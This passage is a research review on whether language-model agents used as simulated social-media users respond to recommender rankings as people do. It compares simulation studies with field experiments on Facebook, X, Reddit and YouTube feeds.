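*SimTok* (Sukiennik, Wang and colleagues, 2025) ran a much smaller loop with short videos. Twenty agents each received five videos per round from a collection of about 4,000, and could watch, like, comment on, save, skip or dislike each one. The recommender used matrix factorisation, a standard form of collaborative filtering, and gave some reactions more weight than others when it retrained.

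Category entropy fell sharply in the first few rounds. It partly recovered when the prompt gave agents a motive for using the app, such as entertainment, but stayed low when the prompt described their personality instead. The paper plots these trends without listing the values.

The default weights treated likes, comments and saves equally and ignored skips. Entropy was also much higher when a comment counted more than a like, a save counted more than a comment, and a skip counted against the video. But twenty agents produce only 100 reactions per round, which is very little for learning about 4,000 videos, so these differences could easily be noise.

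Sukiennik and colleagues also count the agents in a "filter bubble", which they define as having seen fewer categories than the median agent. This measure can't detect a narrowing that affects everyone. If every agent went from twelve categories to three, nobody would be below the median, so the count would be zero.

*EchoTrace* (Park, Lee and Lee, 2026) removes the agents' choices. It starts from people's real histories with films, books and local businesses. It then records the recommender's suggestions as if people had consumed them, retrains the recommender and repeats this over five periods.

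Using the film data and a recommender built on a language model, the researchers split users into two groups by their final positions in the model's embedding space, then traced the same groups back to the start. The distance between the groups' centres grew from 3.73 at the start to 9.29 at the end, whereas a conventional recommender showed little or no systematic separation.

Park and colleagues interpret this as a sign of polarisation. But the two groups had almost identical tastes in film genres, so it is unclear what they were polarised about. Choosing the groups by their final positions also makes them more likely to appear to have moved apart.

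When all the new entries in users' histories were the recommender's own suggestions, the model gave the most attention to one of those suggestions for 86–92% of users, and its accuracy declined over the five periods. When half of the new entries came from people's real behaviour instead, that share fell to 45–65% and accuracy improved.

These three retraining loops have no follow links, and their items come from a fixed catalogue. They can therefore show recommendations narrowing, but not a post spreading through a network or users changing what they write. The simulation in which Huang and colleagues trained a recommender to reward contact between opponents is closer to a social platform, because its agents follow one another and write posts.

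### How retraining magnifies an error in taste

When language models play the users, a retrained ranker learns from the models' choices, which may differ from what people would choose. *Prompt Optimization for User Simulation in Conversational Recommender Systems* (2026) describes the known tendency of simulated users to accept too many recommendations and favour popular items. *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026) reports that when the prompt makes a simulated user more active, it increasingly picks items that don't fit its persona.

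A small error of this kind can grow quickly. Suppose that people like news and hobby videos equally, but the language model playing them is 1.5 times as likely to pick a given news video as a given hobby video. The first feed contains equal numbers of both, so news gets 60% of the choices. If the retrained ranker then matches the feed to the latest choices, the next feed is 60% news, and the agents choose from it with the same bias. The ratio of news to hobby choices grows by half in every round:

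News choices per hobby choice in round n = 1.5ⁿ

News gets 69% of the choices in the second round, 77% in the third and 88% in the fifth. With a fixed ranker, its share would stay at 60%. A ranker that also kept its older training data would drift more slowly, but in the same direction.

Adding more agents wouldn't solve this, because random errors cancel out across thousands of agents but a shared bias doesn't. In the Amazon simulation, a single model, Qwen3-8B, played every agent. If the ranker is also a language model, it may share the simulated users' bias. If both favored news, for example, the ranker would appear to be very good at predicting what users like.

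Real data can limit the drift. In the same example, if half of the training data came from people who choose news and hobby videos equally often, news would level off at about 59% of the feed. This is consistent with EchoTrace, where adding real behaviour made the recommender rely less on its own earlier suggestions.

This matters beyond simulations, because some researchers want to use simulated users to train real recommenders. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026), a survey, mentions a simulator of news readers meant to allow training without real interactions. Some evidence suggests that simulated feedback can help. *Mirroring Users* (2025) fine-tuned a simulator on real users' behaviour and added its choices to a recommender's training data. For films and video games, this gave better recommendations than adding choices from the same language model without fine-tuning. But the paper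 describes only one round of feedback and retraining, and a bias that does little harm in one round could still matter after fifteen.

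## Do simulated users react to a ranked feed as people do?

The order of a feed makes no difference to users who read every post with equal care, and it matters more the more they focus on the top posts. Simulated users can therefore distort a ranker's measured effect even if they like the same content as people do. The most direct test so far suggests that language models favour the top of a feed far more strongly than people do, possibly because of how they process long prompts.

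### Moving two news posts to the top

Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, looked for ways to get users to engage with reliable news. They adapted OASIS and ran 13,835 agents for 20 steps, using GPT-4o mini for all of them. At each step, an agent received a feed of 40 real tweets and could like, comment on or repost any of them, or follow their authors. The whole feed went into one prompt, and the model chose all the agent's actions for that step at once.

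The program drew the tweets at random, gave them random dates within a three-day window and put the newest first. A tweet's position was therefore unrelated to its popularity or the agent's interests. The agents' reactions didn't affect later feeds either, so the simulation was not a closed loop.

Each agent stayed in one of five conditions. In the control condition, the feed was unchanged. In the other four, the program replaced two or four randomly chosen tweets with posts drawn from 35 reputable news outlets. In one of these four conditions, it then moved the two news posts to first and third place, which Li and colleagues call upranking. In another, it kept the news posts in their original positions but displayed a celebrity, such as Taylor Swift or LeBron James, as the author.

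| Condition | News actions per step | News as a share of all actions |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.027 | 1.1% |
| Two news posts, random positions | 0.227 | 7.6% |
| Two news posts, random positions, celebrity names | 0.347 | 15.0% |
| Four news posts, random positions | 0.363 | 12.0% |
| Two news posts, first and third place | 1.618 | 40.8% |

Two news posts at the top of the feed got seven times as much engagement as two placed at random. Doubling the number of news posts raised engagement by only 60%.

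This is because agents largely ignored posts below the top of the feed. In the control condition, they engaged with 85% of the posts in first place but only 0.7% of those in eleventh place or lower. The first three positions received 70% of all actions, so an average post there got about 29 times as many actions as an average post further down. When two news posts are placed at random among 40 positions, the chance that at least one lands in the top three is only 15%. So in most feeds in the random condition, the news was in positions where agents rarely reacted.

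The subject of the post made little difference. In the control feed, an ordinary post in first place received 0.99 actions on average, and a news post that landed there by chance received about the same. Moving two tweets about gardening to the top would probably have raised engagement with gardening by a similar amount. The experiment measures how agents respond to position, so its results are not evidence that they are especially interested in news.

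### Rank in the feed is also order in the prompt

A person has to scroll to see more than a few posts, while a language model gets all 40 at once. But language models don't weight all parts of a long input equally, and early text can have more influence than text in the middle. In this experiment, the first post in the feed is also the first post in the prompt, so we can't tell whether agents were responding to rank or to prompt order. Li and colleagues point this out and advise caution about the size of the upranking effect.

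There may be an even simpler explanation. Dividing the table's first column by its second suggests that agents took roughly three actions per step. A model that works down the list and stops after naming about three actions would produce much the same pattern without judging which posts deserve attention.

The top posts were also the newest, but their recency is probably not the main reason they received actions. The upranking procedure swaps a news post with the post in the target position and doesn't appear to change the news post's date. News posts moved to first place this way still received an average of 1.15 actions.

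The model's bias toward posts early in the prompt could confound results in any simulator that lists posts in ranked order. If the ranker orders posts by likes, the leading post comes first in the prompt, gets more likes because it comes first, and so keeps its lead. A researcher would then attribute inequality in likes to the ranker when part of it comes from the model's position bias. Matching the number of exposures between two conditions doesn't solve this, because an exposure in thirtieth place has almost no effect.

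Y Social has the opposite problem. It picks at random from the shortlist, so an item's position within the shortlist has no effect. Real users presumably fall somewhere between these extremes, and the size of a ranker's effect depends on where they fall.

### How strongly people respond to rank

Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *The Ranking Effect*, tested 585 Reddit users in the United States to measure how a post's position affected whether they selected it. Each participant saw three screenshots of Reddit's r/popular page, each showing ten posts, and had two minutes per screenshot to select one to three posts they would like to read. The researchers rotated the same ten posts through the ten positions, so every post appeared near the top for some participants and near the bottom for others, almost always with the same neighbours.

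Posts in sixth to tenth place had about 40% lower odds of selection than the same posts in first place. For example, a post with a 25% chance of selection at the top has odds of 1 to 3, and reducing those odds by 40% lowers its chance to about 17%. The agents' drop from 85% to 0.7% is a reduction in odds of about 99.9%.

The two figures aren't directly comparable. The participants were given only ten posts and had nothing else to do, whereas the agents were given 40. On a phone, many people would never reach the eleventh post, so the effect on people over a long feed must be larger than 40%. But a longer feed can't explain why agents engaged with 85% of the posts shown first. Li and colleagues correctly cite this experiment as showing that people respond to position in the same direction as agents. But a platform can't use a simulation that gets only the direction right to estimate how much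 it would gain by moving a post.

Only 4.6% of the participants said position had influenced their choices. Asking users why they picked a post is therefore a poor way to measure this effect in people, and probably in agents too. A high rank drew more attention to a post but made no significant difference to how relevant, trustworthy or well made participants thought it was.

Chan and colleagues also showed the numbers of upvotes and comments to some participants and hid them from others. Neither the presence nor the size of these numbers significantly affected selection. Simulated users may be easier to sway. In the OASIS experiment on herding, Yang and colleagues found that agents were more likely than people to follow an initial dislike with further dislikes. If that holds generally, a post that gets an initial dislike would fall in the ranking faster on a platform of agents than on a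 platform of people, especially when the ranker also counts dislikes against it.

However, every post in the human experiment had already reached r/popular, so participants may not have learned much from the vote counts. A single early dislike on an otherwise unrated post is a different kind of signal. The OASIS result may also depend on how its ranker treats disliked posts.

### The match with a field experiment on YouTube

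Li and colleagues also compare their agents with people in a field experiment. Yu and colleagues (2024) had nudged YouTube's recommendations towards news and recorded what people watched. Since the two studies differ in how much news they added, Li and colleagues divide the effect by the dose:

Efficiency = rise in news's share of engagement / rise in news's share of the feed

| | Rise in share of feed | Rise in share of engagement | Efficiency |
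|---|---|---|---|
| People on YouTube | 11.99 points | 16.29 points | 1.36 |
| Agents, two news posts | 4.93 points | 6.55 points | 1.33 |
| Agents, four news posts | 9.86 points | 10.98 points | 1.11 |

The close match between these values depends on how one measures the dose. Yu and colleagues reported a rise of 8.73 points in the share of recommended news. Li and colleagues used the public data to recalculate the rise as 11.99 points, so that exposure and viewing covered the same users and days. That choice is sensible, but with the original figure, the efficiency for people would be 1.87.

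The agents' efficiency also falls as the dose grows. The third and fourth news posts added 4.93 points of exposure and raised the share of engagement by 4.43 points, an efficiency of 0.90. YouTube's dose was larger than either simulated dose, so the four-post condition is the fairest comparison, and it matches YouTube least closely.

A bigger problem is that an agent could come close without reading the posts at all. If an agent clicks at random, raising news from 5% to 10% of the feed raises the share of clicks on news by the same five points, so the efficiency is exactly 1. An agent that always clicks the first post would also score 1 on average if news appears at random positions. The comparison therefore can't detect the agents' fixation on the top of the feed.

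This fixation matters for upranking, which raised the share of engagement by nearly 40 points with the same two posts, an efficiency of about 8. Li and colleagues know of no directly comparable human experiment on moving news up a feed. The match with YouTube supports their result for adding news, but it doesn't validate the much larger result for ranking it higher.

### How many actions an agent may take

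Whether a ranker has an effect can also depend on how active the agents are. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* tests whether recommended posts make agents more active than a chronological feed of posts from followed accounts. It uses two recommenders, one with a general embedding model and the other with TwHIN. Both match posts to the agent by embedding similarity, much as OASIS's X mode does. The feed always has ten posts, and the setting is a mayoral election in a fictional town.

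The table shows average actions per active agent in each round, over ten runs. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the chronological feed.

| Model and setting | Chronological | General recommender | TwHIN recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, at most 12 actions | 11.21 | 11.37 | 11.41 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, at most 20 actions | 15.60 | 16.38 | 16.91* |
| Qwen3.5-4B, strict request to act realistically | 10.08 | 10.63 | 10.70 |
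| Qwen3.5-4B, same request plus reasoning first | 2.11 | 2.09 | 2.14 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, strict request to act realistically | 12.95 | 14.87* | 16.24* |
| Qwen3.5-9B, same request plus reasoning first | 2.30 | 2.23 | 2.27 |

With a limit of 12 actions, the ranker seemed to have no effect on engagement, because agents came close to the limit with every feed. When the limit was raised to 20, the TwHIN recommender increased engagement by 8%.

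But taking 16 actions in response to ten posts is unrealistic. When the researchers asked agents to act realistically and to reason before acting, activity fell to about two actions per round, and the difference between the feeds almost disappeared. Low statistical power doesn't seem to explain this. An 8% increase on 2.11 actions would be about 0.17, and the runs varied so little that ten would probably have been enough to detect it.

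The ranker therefore had its clearest effects when agents behaved least like people. Rankers may still affect realistic agents, because the measure counts only how much agents do, and a ranker could redirect every like to a different post without changing that total. The mix of actions also changed. With the smaller model, new posts fell from 28% of actions at the limit of 20 to 3% in the reasoning condition, while likes rose to 40%. A prompt that makes readers more realistic may therefore also change the supply of content, and a simulation with fewer new posts gives the ranker less to choose from.

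The recommender's effect also depended on model size. Under the strict request, the larger of two models from the same family was 25% more active with the TwHIN recommender than with the chronological feed, while the smaller model showed no significant difference. The researchers suggest that the larger model may be better at representing a persona's interests. Another possibility is that it responds more readily to any text resembling its profile.

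### Which model reads the posts

In the same paper, a reconstruction of an earlier echo-chamber experiment shows that the choice of language model can change even the direction of a result. GPT-4o mini agents ended up with opinions similar to those of their neighbours in the network, with a correlation of 0.41. When the researchers replaced the model with Qwen3.5-4B but kept the same network and rule for choosing posts, the correlation was −0.11.

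*Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* mixes models on one platform. Its 214 simulations rotated five models through the same personas, so each persona ran on different models in different runs. Agents running OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b received 1.42 times their proportional share of comments. The same persona received 23% fewer comments per post with Mistral's Magistral-Small than with gpt-oss-20b.

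| Models on the platform | Variation in comments per post explained by the author's model | Explained by the author's persona |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 10.2% | 8.6% |
| Three | 15.6% | 7.0% |
| Four | 31.7% | 5.6% |

The number of agents also rose with the number of models, from 20 to 40, and the four-model runs did not include Google's Gemma, so the increase in the middle column may not come from variety alone. Still, the author's model explained more than the persona in every case, though most researchers design personas carefully.

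The ranker probably didn't create gpt-oss's advantage. The lead was already there in the first quarter of a run and shrank slightly afterwards, whereas a lead created by the ranker should have grown as popular posts gained exposure. Magistral agents, for instance, commented on gpt-oss posts 72% more than chance would predict in the first quarter and 50% more in the last. All five models favoured gpt-oss posts, so language models seem to share this preference. The phrases that best identified those posts included "merkle root" and "audit trail", which would be unlikely to make posts popular among people.

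When one model simulates every user, researchers can't see its bias toward certain writing styles, because they have no other readers to compare it with. A ranker that counts comments would promote whatever style the model comments on most, and researchers could easily mistake this for an effect of the ranker on human conversation.

Li and colleagues' results are consistent with this. News engagement among their agents differed by at most about 20% between education levels, while adding two news posts at random positions multiplied it by more than eight. The agents had only a name, an age, a gender and an education, so richer personas might matter more. But a simulation can't show how different kinds of people respond to a ranker if its agents all behave much the same.

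### When changing the ranker changes little

*Diverse Minds, Divided Networks* provides a contrasting case, in which part of the ranker seemed to make no difference. It ran 991 simulations, mostly with 100 agents each, to study how the mix of personalities affects polarisation. Its ranker scores each post as follows:

Score = (closeness of opinion + 0.5 × popularity and recency) × boost for followed authors

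Closeness of opinion is 1 if the reader and the author agree completely and 0 if they are at opposite ends of a seven-point scale. The paper says its robustness audit changes these weights, but the audit lists no such change. The listed changes include a longer feed, two other network structures, different activity levels, more memory and a higher sampling temperature.

A separate experiment partly fills this gap by removing closeness of opinion from the feed's ranking score. Across nine personality conditions and four measures of polarisation, 33 of the 36 effects kept the same sign, and their order by size barely changed. The paper concludes that the feed did not create the reported segregation.

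A less reassuring explanation is that closeness of opinion may have had little influence on the feed in the first place, so removing it was a small change. Under the formula, while a post is new enough to earn a recency bonus, being one round newer adds 0.5 to its score before the boost. Being three points closer in opinion, half the width of the scale, adds the same amount. Two rounds of recency can therefore outweigh total disagreement. The test also checks whether the effects of personality survive, not whether the ranker changes polarisation. Removing closeness of opinion could have lowered polarisation equally in every condition without affecting any of those 36 comparisons.

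A change to the survey question had a larger effect. The question, which agents answered privately, had included their previous answer and the average opinion in the posts they had seen. Without this information, only 29 of the 36 effects kept their sign, and opinions became more extreme. Telling agents the average opinion had been pulling them towards it. In a study of rankers, such a prompt could make a feed look persuasive even if the agents had taken little notice of the posts themselves.

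### AI agents on a platform of their own

Moltbook, a Reddit-like site for AI agents that opened in January 2026, allows a test outside the laboratory. The agents are assistants that people set up and sent there, and no experimenter controls what the agents see. In *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?*, Li, Han and Zhang (2026) trained recommenders on nine weeks of activity and tested whether the recommenders could predict which new forums an agent would join in the tenth week.

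Some of the best methods were very simple. Recommending the most popular forums put at least one correct forum in the top ten for 4.4% of agents. Recommending forums that share many members with those an agent already uses did so for 4.5%, not a significant improvement. Methods that build a profile of each agent did worse. The figure was only 1.1% for a method that compares an agent's past posts with each forum's content, and 0.4% for one that uses the agent's self-description. OASIS's X mode ranks strangers' posts in a similar way.

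More data didn't help the personalised methods catch up, even for agents with at least 100 recorded interactions. Predictions also didn't get worse when the gap between training and testing grew from one week to four, whereas predictions about people usually do because their tastes drift.

The result may mean that AI agents have weak tastes of their own and go to whichever forums are active. If simulated users are the same, a personalised ranker has few preferences to use, and a simulation would understate what personalisation does to people. But the test excludes every forum that an agent had already used, so it would miss the clear and stable preference of an agent that returned to the same music forum every day. The data also doesn't record what the agents were shown, so Li, Han and Zhang predict forums instead of posts, and we can't tell from it how agents respond to rank.

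Simulated users also differ from Moltbook's agents because every prompt includes their persona. This may make their interests more consistent, perhaps too consistent compared with those of real people, who aren't reminded of their interests before looking at each feed.

### People among simulated users

In *Understanding Online Polarization Through Human-Agent Interaction in a Synthetic LLM-Based Social Network*, Donkers and Ziegler (2025) studied human readers and used agents only as the other users. They did not test whether agents can stand in for readers. They gave each of 122 participants a private copy of a small social network with 30 agents, who had already been arguing about universal basic income. Participants could read, like, comment and post for ten minutes.

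The experiment made the agents either hostile and certain or moderate and open to doubt, and set the share of recommended posts in favour of a basic income at 70%, 50% or 30%. The agents wrote nothing new during the ten minutes, so the feeds of participants in the same condition drew on the same stock of posts, although each feed adapted to what the person did.

In the polarised version, participants perceived more emotion, stronger group identity and less uncertainty in the discussion. Donkers and Ziegler also report that the recommender's bias interacted with the polarised content to skew how participants engaged. People can therefore respond to a feed that language models have written, so such a platform is useful for testing rankers without access to a company's data.

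The design does avoid the problem of prompt order when it generates the earlier discussion. A language model judges the opinion in each message separately, and a formula converts the distance between that opinion and the agent's own into a probability of reacting. Agents like only messages they agree with, but they may also comment on or repost messages they strongly oppose. But the researchers have to decide in advance how disagreement affects engagement, which is one of the things a simulation with language models should help to discover.

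The experiment changes the mix of posts but not the position of a given post. It also never replaces the participant with an agent, so it doesn't show whether an agent would have reacted the same way.

### Controls for future simulations

The most urgent control is to separate rank from prompt order. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the program could keep the news posts at ranks one and three, print each post's rank next to it, and shuffle the order of the posts in the prompt. If news engagement stayed near 1.6 actions per step, agents would be responding to rank. If it fell to about 0.2, prompt order would explain almost all of the effect. Giving each agent a different order, as the noisy feed in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* does, also lets researchers estimate the effect of position separately from the effect of content.

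In studies of how a ranker affects a whole platform, it may be better for the program to set how far down the feed each agent looks than to leave this to the language model. The program could draw a stopping point for each agent from data on how far people scroll, then show the agent only the posts above it, in random order. This would give the ranker a realistic amount of influence by design. Like current simulations, such a simulation couldn't be used to discover how people respond to rank.

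Chan and colleagues' experiment would also be easy to repeat with agents. It needs only 50 posts in rotating positions, and the results could be compared directly with those from 585 people. Running it with several models would show whether models other than GPT-4o mini, the only one Li and colleagues tested, also focus so heavily on the top of the feed.

A simulation should also include agents that choose at random. They provide a baseline for measures such as efficiency, on which an agent can score near 1 without understanding the posts. Researchers should report how often agents reach the action limit and match agents' average number of actions to human data before comparing rankers. Otherwise, changing the limit can make an effect appear or disappear.

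None of these controls would show that agents respond to the content of a feed as people do. Donkers and Ziegler's platform would be a good place to start testing this, since it keeps the posts fixed and already has human results. Researchers could give an agent the same instructions and feed as a human participant and see whether the recommender's bias skews the agent's likes and comments in the same direction and by a similar amount.

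## Do experiments on real feeds agree with the simulations?

Experiments on real feeds partly agree with the simulations. In both, ranking by engagement favours posts that are already popular. But changing the ranker on real platforms has had only small effects on how people feel about their political opponents. It has also changed how much people use a platform and whom they follow, effects that were mostly absent from the simulations. The largest simulated effects, on inequality of attention and contact between parties, have no direct counterpart in the field experiments.

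### Five rankers over six months

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* is the first experiment to compare several alternative rankers across several real platforms. Its browser extension changed what US desktop users saw on Facebook, X and Reddit between September 2024 and February 2025, a period that included the presidential election. The researchers randomly assigned 9,386 people to one of five rankers or to a control group that kept each platform's own ranking.

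One of the main outcomes is affective polarisation, meaning how much more people like their own party's supporters than the other party's. The index combines the gap in warmth, rated on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100, with the gap in how comfortable people are having friends from each party. The 95% confidence intervals in the table are calculated from the paper's standard errors.

| Ranker | What it does | Effect on affective polarisation (standard deviations) | Effect on time on X (minutes per day) |
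|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moves up posts and comments with constructive wording | −0.015 (−0.052 to 0.022) | +0.15 (−0.02 to 0.33) |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moves down insults, threats and outrage | −0.042 (−0.075 to −0.009) | +0.48 (0.31 to 0.65) |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaces political posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | −0.020 (−0.057 to 0.017) | +0.36 (0.19 to 0.52) |
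| Diverse Approval | Replaces political posts with ones that both parties should value | −0.011 (−0.046 to 0.024) | −0.51 (−0.66 to −0.35) |
| Add News | Adds posts from 95 reliable news outlets | −0.044 (−0.077 to −0.011) | +0.19 (0.00 to 0.37) |

Across all five rankers, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations (0.003 to 0.051). On the thermometer, the gap between the parties averaged about 40 points and shrank by 1.5 (from a 3.0-point decrease to a 0.1-point increase). Part of the change came from people feeling cooler towards their own party. The researchers equate the overall change to reversing two and a half years of rising polarisation in the United States, but it is only about 4% of the gap.

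The result is also fragile, because the researchers registered ten primary outcomes in advance and a p-value of about 0.02 wouldn't be significant after a strict correction for that many tests. All five estimates point in the same direction, which is somewhat reassuring, but they aren't independent because the rankers share a control group. Among participants who had not used X in the two weeks before the experiment, the index changed by only −0.015 (−0.046 to 0.016), so it's unclear whether the rankers work much beyond X.

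Most other attitudes didn't measurably change. The pooled effects, in standard deviations, were 0.020 on support for partisan violence (−0.015 to 0.055), 0.012 on empathy for the other party (−0.043 to 0.067), −0.003 on well-being (−0.040 to 0.034) and −0.024 on political knowledge (−0.114 to 0.066). Even the ranker that added news didn't make people better at telling true headlines from false ones. A secondary outcome, general trust in other people, rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale.

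Participants' experience of the platforms got slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations (0.014 to 0.062), a statistically stronger result than the one on polarisation. The index covers meaningful connections and learning something useful as well as negative experiences, so part of the decline may reflect fewer good experiences, although the researchers describe it as an increase in negative ones. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes caused most of the decline. Both insert posts from accounts the participant doesn't follow, which may push out posts the participant would have valued.

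The paper reports that the five rankers together cut active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook (0.11 to 0.62) and 0.20 on Reddit (0.05 to 0.34), and raised it by 0.32 on X (0.17 to 0.47). These are changes of roughly 7% to 11%. But the figures are almost identical to those it gives for the two Uprank Bridging rankers alone, so they may not cover all five. A simple average of the five separate estimates is −0.29 minutes for Facebook, −0.12 for Reddit and +0.13 for X. With either set of figures, less divisive ranking doesn't always reduce the time users spend on a platform by much, and on X it may even increase it.

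### Bridging works less well on people, as far as anyone can tell

Two of these rankers resemble bridging rankers from the simulations. Diverse Approval is closest to the 2023 ranker by Törnberg and colleagues, which ranked posts by likes from the opposing party. Uprank Bridging is closest to the 2025 ranker by Larooij and Törnberg, which rewarded constructive wording.

Diverse Approval uses ratings from GPT-4o mini instead of counting real likes. The model rates, from 1 to 5, how valuable, interesting and engaging a post would be to an average Republican and to an average Democrat. A post needs at least 3 from both, so one that scores 5 and 2 fails. The researchers did not systematically validate these ratings. The ranker replaces only political posts, but it adds more political posts if they make up less than about 15% of the feed.

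In the 2023 simulation, the bridging feed made conversations more civil and led most comments to cross party lines. In the experiment on X, Diverse Approval had no clear effect on affective polarisation, and people spent about a sixth less time on the platform. The simulation measured what agents wrote and the experiment measured how people felt, so the results don't directly contradict each other. The experiment's paper leaves the toxicity of the posts that participants saw and wrote to a companion study, which will allow a much better comparison.

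The drop in time spent on X points to a weakness in the simulation. Its agents had to comment on one post whenever the program called on them, so they couldn't leave a dull feed as real users can. A simulation that doesn't let agents leave will tend to make any well-behaved feed look commercially harmless.

Ranking constructive wording higher had small effects in both the simulation and the experiment. Larooij and Törnberg's ranker slightly increased the share of follow links that cross party lines, and Uprank Bridging may have slightly reduced affective polarisation, though its interval includes zero. The agreement is weak because the experiment did not measure cross-party following and the simulation did not measure how warmly agents felt about accounts from the other party.

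The two rankers also had different amounts of control. The field version reordered the first 50 posts in the X feed, moving a post by about 15 places on average. The simulated one chose only half of each timeline, but it could select posts from the whole platform.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

The evidence is stronger for rankers that target hostility. The second ranker in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* uses this formula:

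Score = bridging − ½ × divisive persuasion − ½ × toxicity

Each term is an average of scores that classifiers give to the text. Bridging covers qualities such as compassion, respect and curiosity. Divisive persuasion covers tactics such as fearmongering, stereotyping and moral outrage, and toxicity covers insults and threats. Suppose a heartfelt but furious post scores 0.5 for bridging, 0.6 for divisive persuasion and 0.2 for toxicity. Its total is 0.5 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.1. A mild post that scores 0.3 for bridging and zero for the rest totals 0.3, so it ranks higher. A ranker that used only the bridging score would put the furious post first.

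The version with penalties reduced affective polarisation by 0.042 standard deviations, compared with 0.015 for bridging alone. The difference could be due to chance, but it fits an earlier experiment on X by Piccardi and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2025. In July and August 2024, their extension scored political posts for eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic content, such as partisan animosity and support for political violence. A post counted as hostile if it contained at least four of the eight.

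The researchers ran two experiments in parallel, each with its own control group. The extension left the feeds unchanged for three days. For the next week, it moved hostile posts far down the feed for one treatment group and added more hostile posts to the feed for the other.

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Change in exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
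| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment | +2.1 points (0.2 to 4.1) | −2.5 points (−4.8 to −0.2) |
| Warmth towards the other party, asked in the feed | +3.2 points (1.2 to 5.3) | −2.6 points (−4.5 to −0.6) |
| Anger, asked in the feed | −5.1 points (−7.7 to −2.4) | +5.1 points (2.1 to 8.2) |

Removing nearly all hostile posts and adding about a quarter more changed people's feelings by similar amounts. If each post had the same effect, removing posts should have changed feelings about four times as much as adding them. The intervals are wide enough to include that difference, but the added posts may also have had a stronger effect because they came from the participant's own political side. The effects on anger and sadness had disappeared by the survey after the experiment.

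*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* describes its 1.5-point effect as similar to the 2.1 points here. But its effect is a change in the gap between feelings towards the two parties, whereas the 2.1 points are a change in warmth towards the other party alone. The Challenge found no statistically significant change in feelings towards the other party alone when averaging over its five rankers.

In both simulations and field experiments, a ranker can make hostility more or less influential, but the mechanisms seem to differ. In the 2023 simulation, the open feed became more toxic when agents saw upsetting posts from the other side and replied angrily. The experiment on X increased dislike of the other party by showing people hostile posts from their own side. A ranker that shows people only like-minded posts could therefore look civil in the simulation while making real users more hostile.

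The field evidence is also mixed on whether hostile posts get more engagement, which is how the simulation explains their rise. In the 2024 preprint, Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but that hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, however, cites a field experiment in which toxic content did increase engagement. On a platform where hostile posts don't get extra reactions, the simulation's loop of anger and promotion would be much weaker.

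Neither experiment on hostility found a clear commercial penalty. In the 2024 preprint, none of the differences in time on X, posting, reposting or liking were statistically significant, but the experiment had so few participants that it could easily have missed moderate differences.

### Chronological feeds

Researchers have tested chronological feeds on people for longer than they have tested any alternative ranker. Twitter kept nearly two million daily active accounts on such a feed as a randomised control group. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) used this group to measure which politicians benefited from personalised ranking, and found that the mainstream right gained more than the mainstream left in six of seven countries. The experiment measured whose posts the ranker spreads, not whether those posts change anyone's mind.

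In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) tested how feed ranking affected political attitudes around the 2020 US election. They randomly moved some Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for about three months, while others kept the platforms' usual ranking. The study had 23,000 participants on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, according to Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs (2023). People with chronological feeds spent substantially less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not detectably change. For affective polarisation, the estimates were below 0.03 standard deviations, with intervals of about ±0.03, so the study could have missed an effect as small as that of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge.

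The most recent experiment on X's feeds helps explain why the earlier one found so little. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 US users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Before the experiment, 1,206 of them had used the chronological feed, so the researchers could study switching the ranker on as well as off. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, with 95% intervals where the effect or interval is informative.

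| Outcome | Switching the ranker on | Switching the ranker off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 (0.03 to 0.25) | −0.06 (−0.12 to 0.01) |
| Conservative views on policy and current news | +0.12 (0.04 to 0.21) | +0.02, not significant |
| Following conservative activists | +0.18 (0.05 to 0.32) | −0.01, not significant |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | −0.004, not significant | +0.002, not significant |

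Switching the ranker on led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts would still appear in a chronological feed afterwards. This could be why switching the ranker off had no political effect. Gauthier and colleagues also acknowledge that people who had chosen a chronological feed may differ from other users in ways that make them respond more. X's ranker promoted conservative posts and activists at the time, so a ranker that promoted other content might move opinions in another direction or not at all.

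Experiments on real feeds agree with the simulations that chronological feeds favor popular posts less than algorithmic feeds do. The median post in X's algorithmic feed had 933 likes, against 40 in the chronological feed. In Larooij and Törnberg's simulation, chronological ranking moved attention away from the most popular posts. The experiment on X doesn't measure how unequal attention is across the whole platform, but it supports the mechanism in the simulation.

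The experiments and simulations differ on activity. People used Facebook and Instagram less when the feed was chronological, while Larooij and Törnberg's agents reposted and followed about as much with either feed. The simulation could hardly have shown such a drop in use because, as in OASIS, a less appealing feed can't make an agent visit less often.

The simulation and the experiment on X also seem to differ on whom users follow. In the simulation, chronological ranking left the political segregation of the network about as high as before. On X, the ranker changed the political mix of the accounts people followed. These measures are not the same, since following more conservative activists would increase segregation if the follower is conservative but reduce it if the follower is liberal. Still, the experiment makes it harder to assume that a ranker barely affects whom users follow.

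The finding that polarisation doesn't change isn't strong evidence for the simulation, even though the two appear to agree, because segregation and affective polarisation can change independently. Even people's perceptions of their feeds can change more slowly than the content. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024) reports that a week of algorithmic and chronological timelines on X quickly changed the news participants saw, while their attitudes towards their information environment remained largely stable.

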